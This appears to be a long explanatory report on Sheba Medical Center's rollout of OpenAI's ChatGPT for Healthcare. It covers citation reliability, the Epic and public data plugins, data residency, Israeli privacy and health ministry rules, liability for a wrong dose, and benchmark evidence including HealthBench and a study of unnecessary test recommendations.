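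Each citation includes a title, journal, authors and publication date, and the neurologist can select it to see the source. The most basic failure would be to cite a paper that doesn't exist. Fierce Healthcare noted in January that OpenAI had not said in its announcement whether the product had safeguards against this. Retrieval should make such citations rare, because the system can link to documents it has found.

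A real citation that doesn't support the sentence is harder to notice. Suppose the neurologist reads in the answer that a third of stroke patients develop dementia, with a citation to a genuine study. If that study followed people with severe strokes, the figure is far too high for a man who recovered almost completely. The link works, the journal is respectable and the number is in the paper, so a reader will find the mistake only by checking which patients the researchers studied.

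OpenAI has tested the citations in ChatGPT for Clinicians, its version for individual doctors. For 355 examples, three independent physicians each specified the sources a good answer should cite, and the software cited those sources more often than human physicians did, TechTarget reported. This is encouraging evidence that the search finds the right papers, but the comparison did not measure whether each sentence in an answer matched the paper it cited. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* pointed out that OpenAI was testing its own models on its own benchmark.

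Wolters Kluwer took a narrower approach with its AI version of UpToDate, which answers only from material that its own experts have written and reviewed. This keeps out unreliable sources, but the model can still misstate a reliable one, so the company's claim to Fierce Healthcare that the approach eliminates the chance of hallucination is also too strong. Hospitals can now use both products together, because administrators can add UpToDate's AI tool to ChatGPT for Healthcare as a plugin, an optional connection to an outside service.

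Sheba said in its release that every response includes citations. This is very unlikely to apply to a rewritten email, and a clinical answer with citations may still contain claims without a source. For example, an answer could cite a guideline for the choice of screening test but give no source for the follow-up interval it recommends.

Finally, the neurologist checks the answer herself, and both Sheba and OpenAI leave the final decision to her. A proper check means opening the source, finding the relevant passage, seeing whether the patients resembled hers and looking for anything newer. The answer took seconds, but this takes a few minutes per citation, so few doctors will do it for eight citations during a busy clinic. A more realistic habit is to check the one or two statements that would change what she does, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. Even then, she has to resist automation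 bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion when it is wrong.

### The patient's record

If ChatGPT could read the man's chart, the neurologist would not need to remember to type in his medications. The Epic connection that OpenAI introduced on 1 September 2026 makes this possible, and the University of California, San Francisco has been piloting it.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes how a hospital sets up the plugin. The hospital's Epic team requests OpenAI's app from Epic's download catalogue, tests it on made-up patient records, and then repeats the process for the system that holds real ones. The data travels in FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health records. Clinicians sign in with their own Epic accounts and can reach only the charts they could already open. The plugin can read notes, diagnoses, medications, visits and laboratory results,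 but it can't change the record, order a test or send the patient a message. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside the Epic screen so that doctors don't have to switch between programs.

The connection is read-only, so a mistaken summary can't enter the chart unless a person adds it. By contrast, the computer-use agents OpenAI announced in November carry out tasks in other healthcare software.

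A connection makes the model less likely to miss a patient detail, but it still can. The plugin can access only the kinds of data the hospital has approved. If the man's family doctor prescribed a sleeping pill and nobody at the hospital recorded it, the summary won't include it. The model may also overlook something in the chart. OpenAI's sample questions identify patients by record number or full name, and the number is safer because two patients can share a name. OpenAI published favourable safety ratings with the launch, but it still tells clinicians to review the source record and its dates.

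The plugin will work at Sheba only if the hospital runs Epic, because both the setup and the sign-in go through Epic. Sheba's announcement doesn't name its record system, and OpenAI's instructions are written for any customer, so neither shows whether Sheba could use the plugin. If Sheba uses a different system, its programmers would have to build their own link, either through the API or with MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside data that OpenAI supports for custom sources. This would be easier if the record system can supply data in FHIR.

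In November, Avi Tsur mentioned a secure layer between AI tools and patient records. This sounds like the hospital's own link, although a hospital that uses Epic might want such a layer too.

### Public data made for American hospitals

Along with the Epic connection, OpenAI released a plugin that searches nine public databases. It lets a user look up an exact record, such as a drug's current label, instead of running a general search. All nine databases come from American government bodies, and some are much more useful to an Israeli hospital than others. The descriptions below follow OpenAI's *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex*.

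| Database | What it holds | Likely use at Sheba |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Biomedical research, mostly abstracts with some full articles | High, since the research is international |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Clinical trials, their locations and who can join | High, since it lists trials in many countries |
| DailyMed | Official American drug labels | Some, but Israeli labels and brands can differ |
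| RxNorm | Standard drug names and identifiers | Some, mainly for active ingredients |
| openFDA | American recalls and reports of side effects | Some, as an early warning |
| CMS Coverage | What Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pays for | Almost none |
| CMS Open Data | Medicare payments and prescribing | Research only |
| Medicare Care Compare | Quality measures for American facilities | Research only |
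| NPI Registry | Identification numbers of American clinicians and organisations | Almost none |

The neurologist could use the first two to look for new studies and for a trial her patient might join. DailyMed needs more caution, because an answer based on an official US label looks authoritative even where the Israeli label has a different warning. Users must also keep patient details out of these searches, because the searches can go to the organisation that runs the database.

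Many of the other plugins are also geared toward American healthcare, and Sheba can leave them switched off. Stedi and TriZetto check whether an insurer covers a patient, and Turquoise Health compares the prices that American hospitals have negotiated.

### Notes, letters and discharge summaries

Much of the product's daily use may be for paperwork rather than diagnosis. Teams can save and share templates for discharge summaries, letters and instructions to patients. A template is a standard request with gaps for the details of the case. One of OpenAI's samples, for a patient leaving hospital, covers active problems, medications, pending test results, how well the patient manages daily tasks, and follow-up appointments. The fixed list is useful because a tired doctor can easily forget a pending blood test. But if a template leaves something out, every letter that staff write with it may leave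 it out too.

OpenAI's sample for a clinical note shows a more serious danger. A pediatrician describes a three-year-old boy with fever, cough, wheezing and suspected bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. She asks for a thorough note with history, examination, assessment and plan, in the format of a real chart, but supplies no examination findings. If the model fills in typical values for the boy's breathing rate and oxygen level instead of leaving them blank, a doctor in a hurry might sign a record of an examination that nobody carried out. The note has no citation to check, so the doctor has to compare the draft with what she saw and did.

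### Controls over access and data

The hospital manages accounts centrally and can link them to its staff directory, so employees lose access when they leave. It also gets audit logs. If the neurologist's patient later came to harm, the hospital could look up the neurologist's conversation and see which connected apps the system had called, but the log would not show whether the neurologist had read the sources.

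OpenAI encrypts business customers' data in storage and in transit, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Expands Global Data Residency Options for Business Customers*, and customers can manage their own encryption keys. If a hospital withdraws its key, its stored conversations become unreadable, even to OpenAI. The key gives less protection while the product is in use, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer.

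Sheba cannot choose to have its data stored in Israel. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten places where customers can have conversations and files stored: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Europe, the United States and the Emirates also offer local processing, in which the model runs on chips in the same region as the stored data.

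The Emirates are closest to Israel, but processing there offers fewer models and no searches of OpenAI's internal index, which healthcare workspaces rely on for web searches. Europe looks more practical, and OpenAI extended local processing there to ChatGPT for Healthcare customers in January, according to an update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

Even then, some data can leave the region. OpenAI says that text extraction from uploaded PDF or Word files and the routing of requests may happen elsewhere, and that third-party services follow their own terms. It gives no location guarantee for features still in testing. That could matter to a hospital with early access to new models, although Sheba expects to get that access through the API, which has separate rules.

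### Hebrew and Arabic

The neurologist in OpenAI's example writes in English. At Sheba she might write in Hebrew, with drug names and abbreviations in English, and ask about a Hebrew protocol and a literature that is mostly in English. Current language models handle such mixtures, but a search is more likely to miss relevant text when it is in a different language from the question. For example, a search in English may miss the right paragraph of a Hebrew document, particularly if the paragraph uses the hospital's own abbreviations.

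The public statements on the deployment offer little evidence of how well ChatGPT for Healthcare answers in Hebrew or Arabic. Sheba's release doesn't mention language. OpenAI reported in September that the physicians who help it evaluate health answers work across 49 languages, but it did not name the languages or give separate results for each. Hebrew and Arabic may well be among them, but a combined figure for all the languages would still be weak evidence of quality in either, especially if most of the answers were in English.

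Sheba could learn a good deal by having clinicians ask the same questions in Hebrew and in English and checking whether the system finds the same protocol and makes the same recommendation. Arabic, the first language of about a fifth of Israelis, matters most in the materials patients take home. OpenAI promotes the product for translating such materials, and a clear Arabic discharge sheet would help a family that now gets one only in Hebrew. But a doctor who can't read Arabic can't check the translation, and a wrong dose or a missing "not" could hurt someone. The hospital will need someone who reads Arabic to check those sheets, or standard texts that such a person has already approved.

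## Patient data, Israeli rules and responsibility for mistakes

In its July release, Sheba Medical Center made three safety promises that are useful but cover less than a patient might assume. It said that OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data, that security measures, data isolation and audit capabilities will protect patient information, and that Sheba's own professionals will remain solely responsible for all medical decisions.

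### What the promises cover

The first promise bars OpenAI from training future versions of ChatGPT on Sheba patients' details. OpenAI can still receive patient information and use it for some purposes besides answering questions. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's standard healthcare contract lets the company use such information for its own "proper management and administration" and to meet its legal duties. OpenAI may have changed those terms since, and Sheba may have negotiated others.

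It is less clear what Sheba will deliberately send OpenAI, either as feedback or as the "clinical insights" it has promised. A useful report of a mistake normally includes the question and the answer, and the question may describe a patient. Suppose a doctor reports that ChatGPT missed a case of sepsis. OpenAI's engineers could use the report to fix the search, write a new test, or invent similar cases for training. Inventing training cases would come close to what Sheba has ruled out, and neither organisation has explained which uses are allowed. Statistics on the kinds of questions doctors ask would raise much less concern than excerpts from their conversations.

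OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), written for American customers, forbids them to include patient information in support requests, even in screenshots. If the same rule applies at Sheba, a doctor reporting a dangerous answer through OpenAI's support desk will first have to remove the patient's details, possibly including the one that caused the error.

Data isolation keeps each customer's information separate, and audit logs let the hospital look up who asked what. Some everyday risks remain. According to the same guide, OpenAI keeps conversations for as long as the contract lasts unless a user deletes them or the hospital chooses a shorter period. The hospital has to monitor its own users and secure their devices. The app may store unfinished messages on those devices, and Sheba's clinicians will be using phones, which can be lost.

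OpenAI tells American customers not to use patient information with early-access features in the ChatGPT workspace. Its health privacy contract also excludes some optional functions, including one that draws on a user's past chats, which is off by default. Sheba expects to get early access to new models through the API, where American customers generally need special retention settings before they send patient data. Sheba's researchers will have to check that equivalent settings cover unreleased models.

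The promise about decisions is different because it mainly assigns responsibility. Sheba did not say how it will help its professionals meet that responsibility, for instance by giving them time to check ChatGPT's answers.

### HIPAA and the Business Associate Agreement

OpenAI describes the product's privacy protections mostly in terms of HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. HIPAA restricts how health care providers, insurers and their suppliers use and disclose patient information, and requires them to secure it and report breaches. A hospital covered by HIPAA generally has to sign a Business Associate Agreement with an outside company to which it sends patient information.

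In its standard version of the agreement, OpenAI promises to use appropriate safeguards, report unauthorised disclosures promptly and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, OpenAI will certify on request that it has returned or destroyed the information. The customer guarantees that it has obtained any consents OpenAI's work may require.

Sheba would benefit from similar terms in its own contract, but they would not make the deployment lawful in Israel. American officials enforce HIPAA against American organisations. The standard agreement describes the customer as an organisation covered by HIPAA or a supplier to one, and Sheba is most likely neither. The agreement gives the US health secretary access to OpenAI's compliance records but gives no equivalent access to an Israeli regulator. OpenAI warns customers that following its guide does not ensure compliance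 even with HIPAA.

Sheba wrote that its safeguards "align with healthcare regulatory requirements" but did not name a country. Its lawyers have presumably dealt with Israeli law, but outsiders cannot check this while the contract is private.

### Israeli privacy law

Israel's main privacy statute is the Protection of Privacy Law of 1981. Amendment 13, in force since August 2025, brought the law's definitions closer to those of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It also created a broad class of "especially sensitive data", which includes medical information, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Israel*.

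An organisation may process personal information in a database only for the database's lawful purpose and only with the controller's authorisation, according to Eduverse's *Israel — Protection of Privacy Law, 5741-1981 (incl. Amendment 13)*. This long-standing principle is the most important one for the OpenAI agreement. The controller is the body that decides what the data is for. For patient records at Sheba, that is the hospital, so OpenAI may handle them only as Sheba allows.

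Sheba is also limited in which uses of patient data it can allow. It holds a patient's record to treat her, and using ChatGPT to help her doctor easily fits that purpose. Using her record to improve OpenAI's product for hospitals in other countries fits it much less well, and would probably require her consent or the removal of everything that could identify her. The undefined "clinical insights" are therefore the most legally delicate part of the agreement.

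Hospitals must appoint a data protection officer, according to the Israeli law firm Herzog. Enforcement has also become tougher. *Israel marks a new era in privacy law*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes the regulator's powers to impose heavy fines, run criminal investigations and order an organisation to suspend data processing. A suspension could hurt Sheba more than a fine if its wards depended on ChatGPT for Healthcare.

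### Health Ministry rules on cloud services and data

The Health Ministry regulates much of digital medicine through circulars, which are instructions from its director general. The Chambers legal guide *Digital Healthcare 2025* (Cohen and Bareket, 2025) says the ministry intends them to bind hospitals and health funds, although some funds partly dispute this. Sheba is state-owned, so it is in a poor position to dispute that the circulars are binding.

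Circular 2/2021 covers cloud computing, which includes ChatGPT because it runs on computers outside the hospital. According to Goldfarb's *Israeli Healthcare and Life Sciences Legal Update* (2021), the hospital's own cloud committee can approve the service if the risk is low or moderate. If the risk is high, the hospital also needs the opinion of a committee at the ministry. In every case, it needs a written contract that covers the supplier's cybersecurity duties and the hospital's means of supervision, according to Israel Desks' *February Edition 2023* (2023).

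A service that receives patients' details, runs abroad and influences treatment looks like a high risk. Sheba has not disclosed how its committee classified ChatGPT for Healthcare or whether the ministry's committee gave an opinion. In a ministry review, the state would in effect be reviewing its own hospital, which is a good reason to publish the result.

OpenAI offers no storage in Israel, so the rules on sending data abroad apply as soon as a doctor enters a patient's details. According to Goldfarb, hospitals may generally use computing services in a country whose law protects data at least as well as Israel's, and the European Union qualifies. Europe is therefore the simplest choice legally as well as technically. The United States has no general privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so a transfer there would probably need another legal basis, such as a contract that binds the recipient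 to Israeli standards. Sheba may need such a contract even if it stores data in Europe, because some data can still leave the region.

In 2018 the ministry also issued two circulars on the use of health data for research and commercial purposes, according to Herzog's *New Regulation on the Use of Health Data* (2018). Stoler's *Israel Moves to Regulate Big Data Health Applications* (2018) describes a ministry memo from that January, which set out when hospitals had to notify patients that outside companies were using their data, even in anonymous form. Several hospitals had been testing AI software that helped doctors decide whether to operate, without telling the patients. Sheba may therefore have to tell patients about the data it sends OpenAI, even if it removes their names.

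If Sheba tests a new model in a way that affects patients' care, an ethics committee will have to review the trial. Israel's health ministry has given these committees a list of ethical, clinical and technical questions to ask about AI, according to Goldfarb's *Israeli Ministry of Health* (2024).

Chambers notes that the ministry also regulates software that counts as a medical device. OpenAI tries to keep its product out of that category. Its *Service terms* forbid customers to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images, ECG traces or genetic sequences. Sheba will need to make this rule clear, because a doctor with the app on her phone can photograph an ECG in seconds.

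### Regulation of medical AI in November 2026

Arab 48, relaying an article in the newspaper Haaretz, reported that Israel had no comprehensive law on AI in health care as of November 2026. Health organisations relied on existing rules, such as privacy law, and on the standards of international regulators. The Health Ministry's policy was to keep a doctor involved in decisions, so that an AI recommendation enters a patient's file only with the doctor's approval. Yoel Ben Or, a ministry official, said that medical institutions would need internal systems to approve and monitor AI tools, and that the ministry would supervise them.

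Under that plan, Sheba would judge its own deployment. One argument for this is that a hospital knows its wards better than a ministry committee does and can act faster when something goes wrong. But ARC has most of the hospital's AI expertise and also a stake in the rollout's success, so the plan would work better at Sheba if someone outside ARC had the authority to stop the project.

In July 2026, the ministry and the Israel Innovation Authority also picked three companies to pilot AI systems that could make clinical decisions with little or no physician oversight (Russ, 2026, *Israel Launches Regulatory Sandbox to Test Autonomous Medical AI Systems*). One system will interpret routine home ultrasound scans of pregnant women without a physician reviewing every scan. Another will recommend changes to heart failure patients' medication under a protocol that a doctor has set.

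None of the three pilots is at Sheba. Their tasks are narrow enough for researchers to count the errors, but ChatGPT for Healthcare answers whatever a clinician types, so removing the doctor would be much harder to justify.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

The Patient's Rights Law of 1996 requires informed consent to treatment and obliges clinicians and hospitals to keep medical information confidential. Before treatment, a doctor must explain the diagnosis, the expected benefits, the risks and the alternatives, and must say if the treatment is innovative. An ordinary antibiotic is not an innovative treatment, even if the doctor chose it in an innovative way, with help from ChatGPT.

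The Israel Medical Association's ethics bureau addressed the question in April 2026, in its rules of ethics for the use of AI in medicine. These are professional rules rather than law. They treat different uses differently:

| Use of AI | What the ethics rules require |
|---|---|
| It has a real influence on a diagnosis or treatment | Tell the patient, explain the tool's role and the human oversight; consent forms part of consent to the treatment |
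| Routine, technical or administrative work with no direct effect on clinical decisions | General consent, without telling each patient |
| Training an AI tool on a patient's personal information | Tell the patient, if the doctor knows about it |
| Commercial use of patient information collected in AI systems | The patient's informed consent |

By this standard, most discharge letters would need no special notice. Clinical questions are harder. ChatGPT has probably not influenced treatment if a doctor uses it to confirm a dose she already knew, but it clearly has if she orders a scan because it suggested a disease she hadn't considered. Doctors don't normally tell patients which textbook they consulted, and many will see ChatGPT the same way. According to The Jerusalem Post, the bureau's chairman took a stricter view, telling a Knesset discussion that a doctor must disclose when an answer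 to a patient comes from AI. Sheba will have to give its staff examples, because the standard's wording alone won't settle these cases.

Jacob Sosna, head of imaging at Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem, gave a good example of how disclosing the use of AI can go wrong at the same November conference where Avi Tsur spoke about Sheba's plans. A woman went home after a brain CT, opened the hospital's patient portal and saw that an AI system had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. She could not reach anyone by phone at that hour and rushed to another hospital's emergency department, where she learned that it was a false alarm. She knew that AI had been involved, but nobody had told her how much weight to give its finding.

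According to ynet, Sosna said that patients in Switzerland must explicitly consent to the use of AI tools in their care, that patients in France may refuse it, and that Israel has no such regulation. Sosna cited no statute for the Swiss or French rule. The AI provision in France's 2021 bioethics law requires professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning to make sure the patient knows. The right to refuse comes instead from France's general law on consent to treatment. For Switzerland, it is unclear whether Sosna meant a rule specific to AI or the ordinary requirement of consent, which Israel also has.

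Explicit consent would require staff to ask every patient, which at Sheba means well over a million visits a year. If patients instead had a right to refuse, staff would have to inform everyone but make other arrangements only for those who object. A refusal would be awkward to honour with ChatGPT, because a doctor may already have asked it about the disease in general without entering anything about that patient. With an image-reading system, a hospital can simply leave out the patient's scan. Sheba has not announced what it will tell patients or whether they will be able to opt out.

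### Who answers for a wrong dose

An invented case illustrates how responsibility for a mistake might be divided. A woman who weighs 80 kilograms arrives at the emergency department with a blood clot in her lung. The doctor asks ChatGPT for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. ChatGPT suggests 80 milligrams twice a day and cites a real guideline. This is the usual dose for her weight, but her kidneys are failing and clear the drug slowly, so she should get 80 milligrams once a day. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and two days later the patient has a serious bleed.

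The doctor is the most obvious person to answer for it. Checking kidney function before prescribing this drug is standard practice, and the citation doesn't excuse her from it. The medical association's rules place final responsibility for a clinical decision on the physician, who has to make sure that a recommendation suits the particular patient. Under OpenAI's terms, users should also always verify the information and not rely "primarily or solely on the output".

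The hospital would probably be liable as well. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and since the state owns Sheba, the compensation would most likely be public money. The hospital could also be at fault itself if it had introduced the product without proper training or testing. In the position paper described by The Jerusalem Post, the medical association asks organisations to work out in advance how a system could fail, train its users, set up a way to report incidents and keep monitoring performance. A pharmacist or the nurse giving the injection might also have caught the dosing error. In its own June 2026 position, the nurses' ethics bureau stressed human supervision of AI.

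How the error arose could shift the shares of blame:

- If the doctor left the kidney result out of her question, the mistake is largely hers.
- If she included it and the model ignored it, the product failed, although she still knew the result.
- If the dose came from an outdated hospital protocol, the hospital failed to maintain its documents.
- If the model was reading the patient's record through a link that left out laboratory results, the fault may lie with whoever set up the link and did not warn the staff.

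OpenAI has protected itself well by contract. In the 2024 version of its standard terms, it accepts no liability for diagnosis or treatment and requires the customer to test the service for accuracy in its own uses. It caps its total liability under the healthcare addendum at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. These hospital terms have much the same effect as OpenAI's general terms of use. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, said the company meant those general terms to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

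These terms limit what a hospital can recover from OpenAI, but they do not bind a patient, who did not sign them and could sue the company directly. She would have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and that ChatGPT's answer caused her injury even though a doctor had approved the answer. The outcome is hard to predict because, according to The Jerusalem Post, liability for a wrong AI recommendation is not yet fully regulated.

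Liat Nadai Arad of Ichilov hospital told the November conference that responsibility ultimately falls on the doctor and that she hopes it stays there. This makes sense because the doctor has examined the patient, holds a licence and can reject the software's suggestion. Doctors who must answer for the result also have a reason to check the suggestion. Patients benefit too, because an identifiable person has to explain what happened, instead of a doctor, a hospital and a software company all blaming one another.

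Tsur raised the main objection at the same event. Tsur's ideal is a centaur, in which a human directs a powerful machine. The danger is a "reverse centaur", in which the machine makes the decisions and the human only signs and takes the blame. Liability makes people more careful only if they have a real chance to be careful. A doctor at Sheba will not have chosen the product, cannot inspect the model and does not set her own workload. If the hospital expects the product to save time and assigns her more patients, she will have less time to check its answers, and automation bias will make a fluent answer harder to doubt.

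Israeli doctors already receive enough AI recommendations to make cursory review a practical worry. According to Arab 48, Ran Balicer of the health fund Clalit said that one system had produced 350,000 recommendations in a month, and that doctors had reviewed them and found the proposed changes appropriate. At one minute each, the reviews would take almost 6,000 hours. The recommendations may well have been excellent, but doctors who barely looked at them would have given much the same verdict.

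The ethics rules may also push doctors toward accepting an AI tool's suggestions, because agreeing takes less writing. Under the rules, a doctor who departs from the recommendation of a tool that has become a professional standard should record the reasons in the patient's file. The rules contain no such advice for a doctor who follows the recommendation.

Leaving liability with the doctor seems fair in the enoxaparin case, since any careful physician would have looked at the kidney result. It is much less fair for an error that she could have found only by reading a 40-page guideline during a shift. The hospital is better placed to carry that risk, because it can test the product, set the workload and negotiate with OpenAI. Nadai Arad also said it was unfair to hand doctors AI tools and leave them to cope alone. Sheba could openly accept this share of the risk by promising to support staff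 who used the product as it had trained them to.

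## Tests on written medical cases, with models alone and with doctors using them

Leaving responsibility with the doctor works best if ChatGPT is rarely wrong and the doctor usually notices its mistakes. Researchers have tested both conditions mainly with written cases, which describe real or invented patients. Physicians decide beforehand what a good answer to each case should contain. Written cases are cheap, a model's mistakes on them harm no patients, and researchers can give the same case to a hundred doctors.

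### HealthBench

OpenAI mainly tests its models' medical answers with HealthBench, a public benchmark that it built. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write the test's 5,000 realistic conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the reply.

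Physicians also wrote a checklist for every conversation. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, according to TechRound. A reply earns up to ten points for each criterion it meets and loses points for advice that could mislead the user. The final score is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a man writes that his chest feels tight and his left arm aches. An invented checklist might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for plain language, and take away 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. A reply that tells him in plain language to call an ambulance at once, but asks him nothing, gets 14 of the 20 available points, or 0.7. If the reply also says he can wait until morning should the pain ease, it gets 6 points, or 0.3.

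Checklists suit medicine better than multiple choice because two good doctors can reply differently to the same patient. OpenAI warned in January that checklist scores are not percentage accuracy. A model that scores 60 out of 100 may have lost most of the other 40 points by leaving out things the physicians wanted to see, rather than by giving wrong answers.

The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, because few doctors would agree to mark thousands of replies each time a new model comes out. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grades with physicians' grades. Even so, two models from one company could have the same weaknesses, and a mistake the grader misses does not lower the score.

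OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for four versions of the test, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. HealthBench Professional covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. HealthBench Hard is a selection of difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
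| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

HealthBench Professional is the most relevant version for Sheba, and it shows the largest improvement, almost 13 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Longer replies don't explain the gain, because GPT-5.5's replies were longer than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI also adjusts scores for length, since a long reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist. On this test it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

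On the original HealthBench, the same models differ by less than two points. OpenAI believes this test is nearing its noise ceiling, the level at which score differences reflect quirks of the checklists and grading more than the quality of the answers. It recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

The way OpenAI runs the test also affects the scores. On 22 September it revised GPT-6 Astra's figures because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The table shows the corrected scores, but GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

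OpenAI also reported in April that GPT-5.4, running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, had outscored physicians on HealthBench Professional, with the largest gains in documentation and research. The test does not cover work inside a hospital's record system or rules specific to one institution. Sheba wants the product partly for use with its own protocols, so it will need a separate test for those.

### Independent comparisons

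In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, outside researchers compared three general models with OpenEvidence and the AI version of UpToDate, products that a hospital might buy instead of OpenAI's. The general models did better on three medical benchmarks, according to Darwin Research's *Study finds general-purpose LLMs perform better than specialized clinical AI tools* (2026). They were GPT-5.2, the model behind ChatGPT for Healthcare at its launch, and models from Google and Anthropic.

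This is better evidence for OpenAI than the company's own tests, and it weakens the assumption that a specialised medical product must have more medical knowledge, but it doesn't settle which product a hospital should choose. One of the benchmarks consisted of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and an exam score doesn't reflect the fact that UpToDate draws only on material its experts have reviewed. The researchers also didn't test the whole ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace, with its literature search and hospital documents.

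Exam questions have a right answer, but much of a doctor's work is keeping several possibilities open. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) described a test of several models on 29 written cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis but persistently weaker at differential diagnosis. Their lists of possible conditions were too narrow, and the models did not maintain these lists well as the case went on.

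The neurologist asking about her stroke patient's memory wants this kind of list, and a test that scores only the final diagnosis would hardly show whether a model can provide a good one.

### Answers based on patients' records

Alongside the Epic integration in September, OpenAI also published an evaluation of answers that draw on patients' records. Physicians assessed responses in 27 kinds of clinical work, such as preparing for a visit, reviewing medications and summarising a patient for a colleague taking over. They gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1% of the responses safe.

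The remaining 0.9% is about 39 ratings. At the same rate, about 90 of every 10,000 answers would not be safe. A thousand people at a hospital, each asking two questions a day, would receive 10,000 answers in one working week.

OpenAI did not explain what was wrong in those 39 cases. An ambiguous date and a missing allergy might both count as unsafe, but they are very different risks. OpenAI also did not report separate results for each kind of work, which had about 160 ratings on average. If physicians found nothing unsafe in 160 independent ratings of medication reviews, the true rate could still be almost 2%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. And if several physicians rated the same response, the evaluation covered fewer responses than ratings.

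There are several reasons not to apply the 99.1% to Sheba:

- The evaluation tested answers with access to a record, and Sheba has not announced such a link.
- Sheba's notes mix Hebrew with English terms and abbreviations. A model could misread them in ways that it would not misread an American chart.
- Physicians rated the responses for OpenAI, which chose the tasks. Sheba's staff will ask other questions, including careless ones.
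- The figure describes responses, and harm also depends on what the doctor does next. She may catch an unsafe answer, or she may misread a safe one.

The rate at Sheba could be higher or lower, but even a rate as low as 90 in 10,000 leaves a busy hospital with errors to catch.

In a second evaluation, physicians reviewed hundreds of answers to difficult questions based on large American health datasets. They rated the accuracy of more than 93% of the answers as "good" or better for each of five connected sources. The rest fell short even though the system could look up the official data, so its answers still need checking, particularly when a doctor wants an exact figure.

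### Tests and treatments that patients don't need

An answer can be unsafe because it misses a disease, gives a wrong dose or leads doctors to harm patients by doing too much. An unneeded MRI of the back may show a bulging disc that causes no symptoms, and the patient may then worry, return for more tests or even have treatment for it.

In October 2026, researchers from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the health fund Clalit published a study of this problem in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to ynet, Dean Ariel, a family doctor at Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion led the work, with Stav Andelman of Beilinson hospital. They started from 15 recommendations by Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against tests and treatments of little value.

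For each recommendation, the team wrote ten cases in which a doctor should withhold a test or treatment and five similar ones in which the patient needed it. A young man whose back began to hurt after he helped a friend move house does not need a scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and now has new back pain at night does. The pairing is useful because a model that refused every scan would do well on the first kind of case and fail the second.

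Six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered all 225 cases three times, for a total of 4,050 answers, according to Báo Mới's *AI y tế 'thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót'*. They recommended care in 5.4% of the cases where the patient did not need it, and advised against care in 0.6% of the cases where the patient did.

Most of the mistakes concerned two topics. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports error rates of 42.8% for ultrasound of small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance, and 28.3% for electrocardiograms in low-risk patients. Each topic had ten "hold back" cases, on which the six models gave a total of 180 answers. The two topics therefore account for about 77 and 51 of the study's roughly 146 mistakes. On the other 13 topics combined, the models recommended unneeded care less than 1% of the time, and on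 eight of them they never did.

Doctors also disagree about both topics. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology take different approaches to thyroid nodules smaller than a centimetre, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. The unneeded electrocardiograms were mostly for patients with palpitations, and many careful doctors would order one for them. Some of the "errors" are therefore disagreements with the standard the researchers chose. A hospital can reduce this kind of error by deciding which rule to follow and putting it in the documents ChatGPT searches.

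Differences between models matter more for Sheba than their average result. Laban told The Jewish Chronicle that on identical cases, one model recommended unneeded tests less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time. Sheba is buying access to OpenAI's models, which the company will keep replacing, so Sheba can't predict their performance from a combined figure for three companies. A doctor would probably not have caught an unneeded recommendation by asking the same model again, since each model rarely changed its recommendation over the three attempts.

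The researchers tested the models only in English and with a single question per case. An AI system first graded the answers, and physicians then reviewed the grades. The researchers did not test whether a model keeps its answer when someone disputes it, which Ariel and Laban want to study next. This gap is important because doctors often order scans when anxious patients insist on them.

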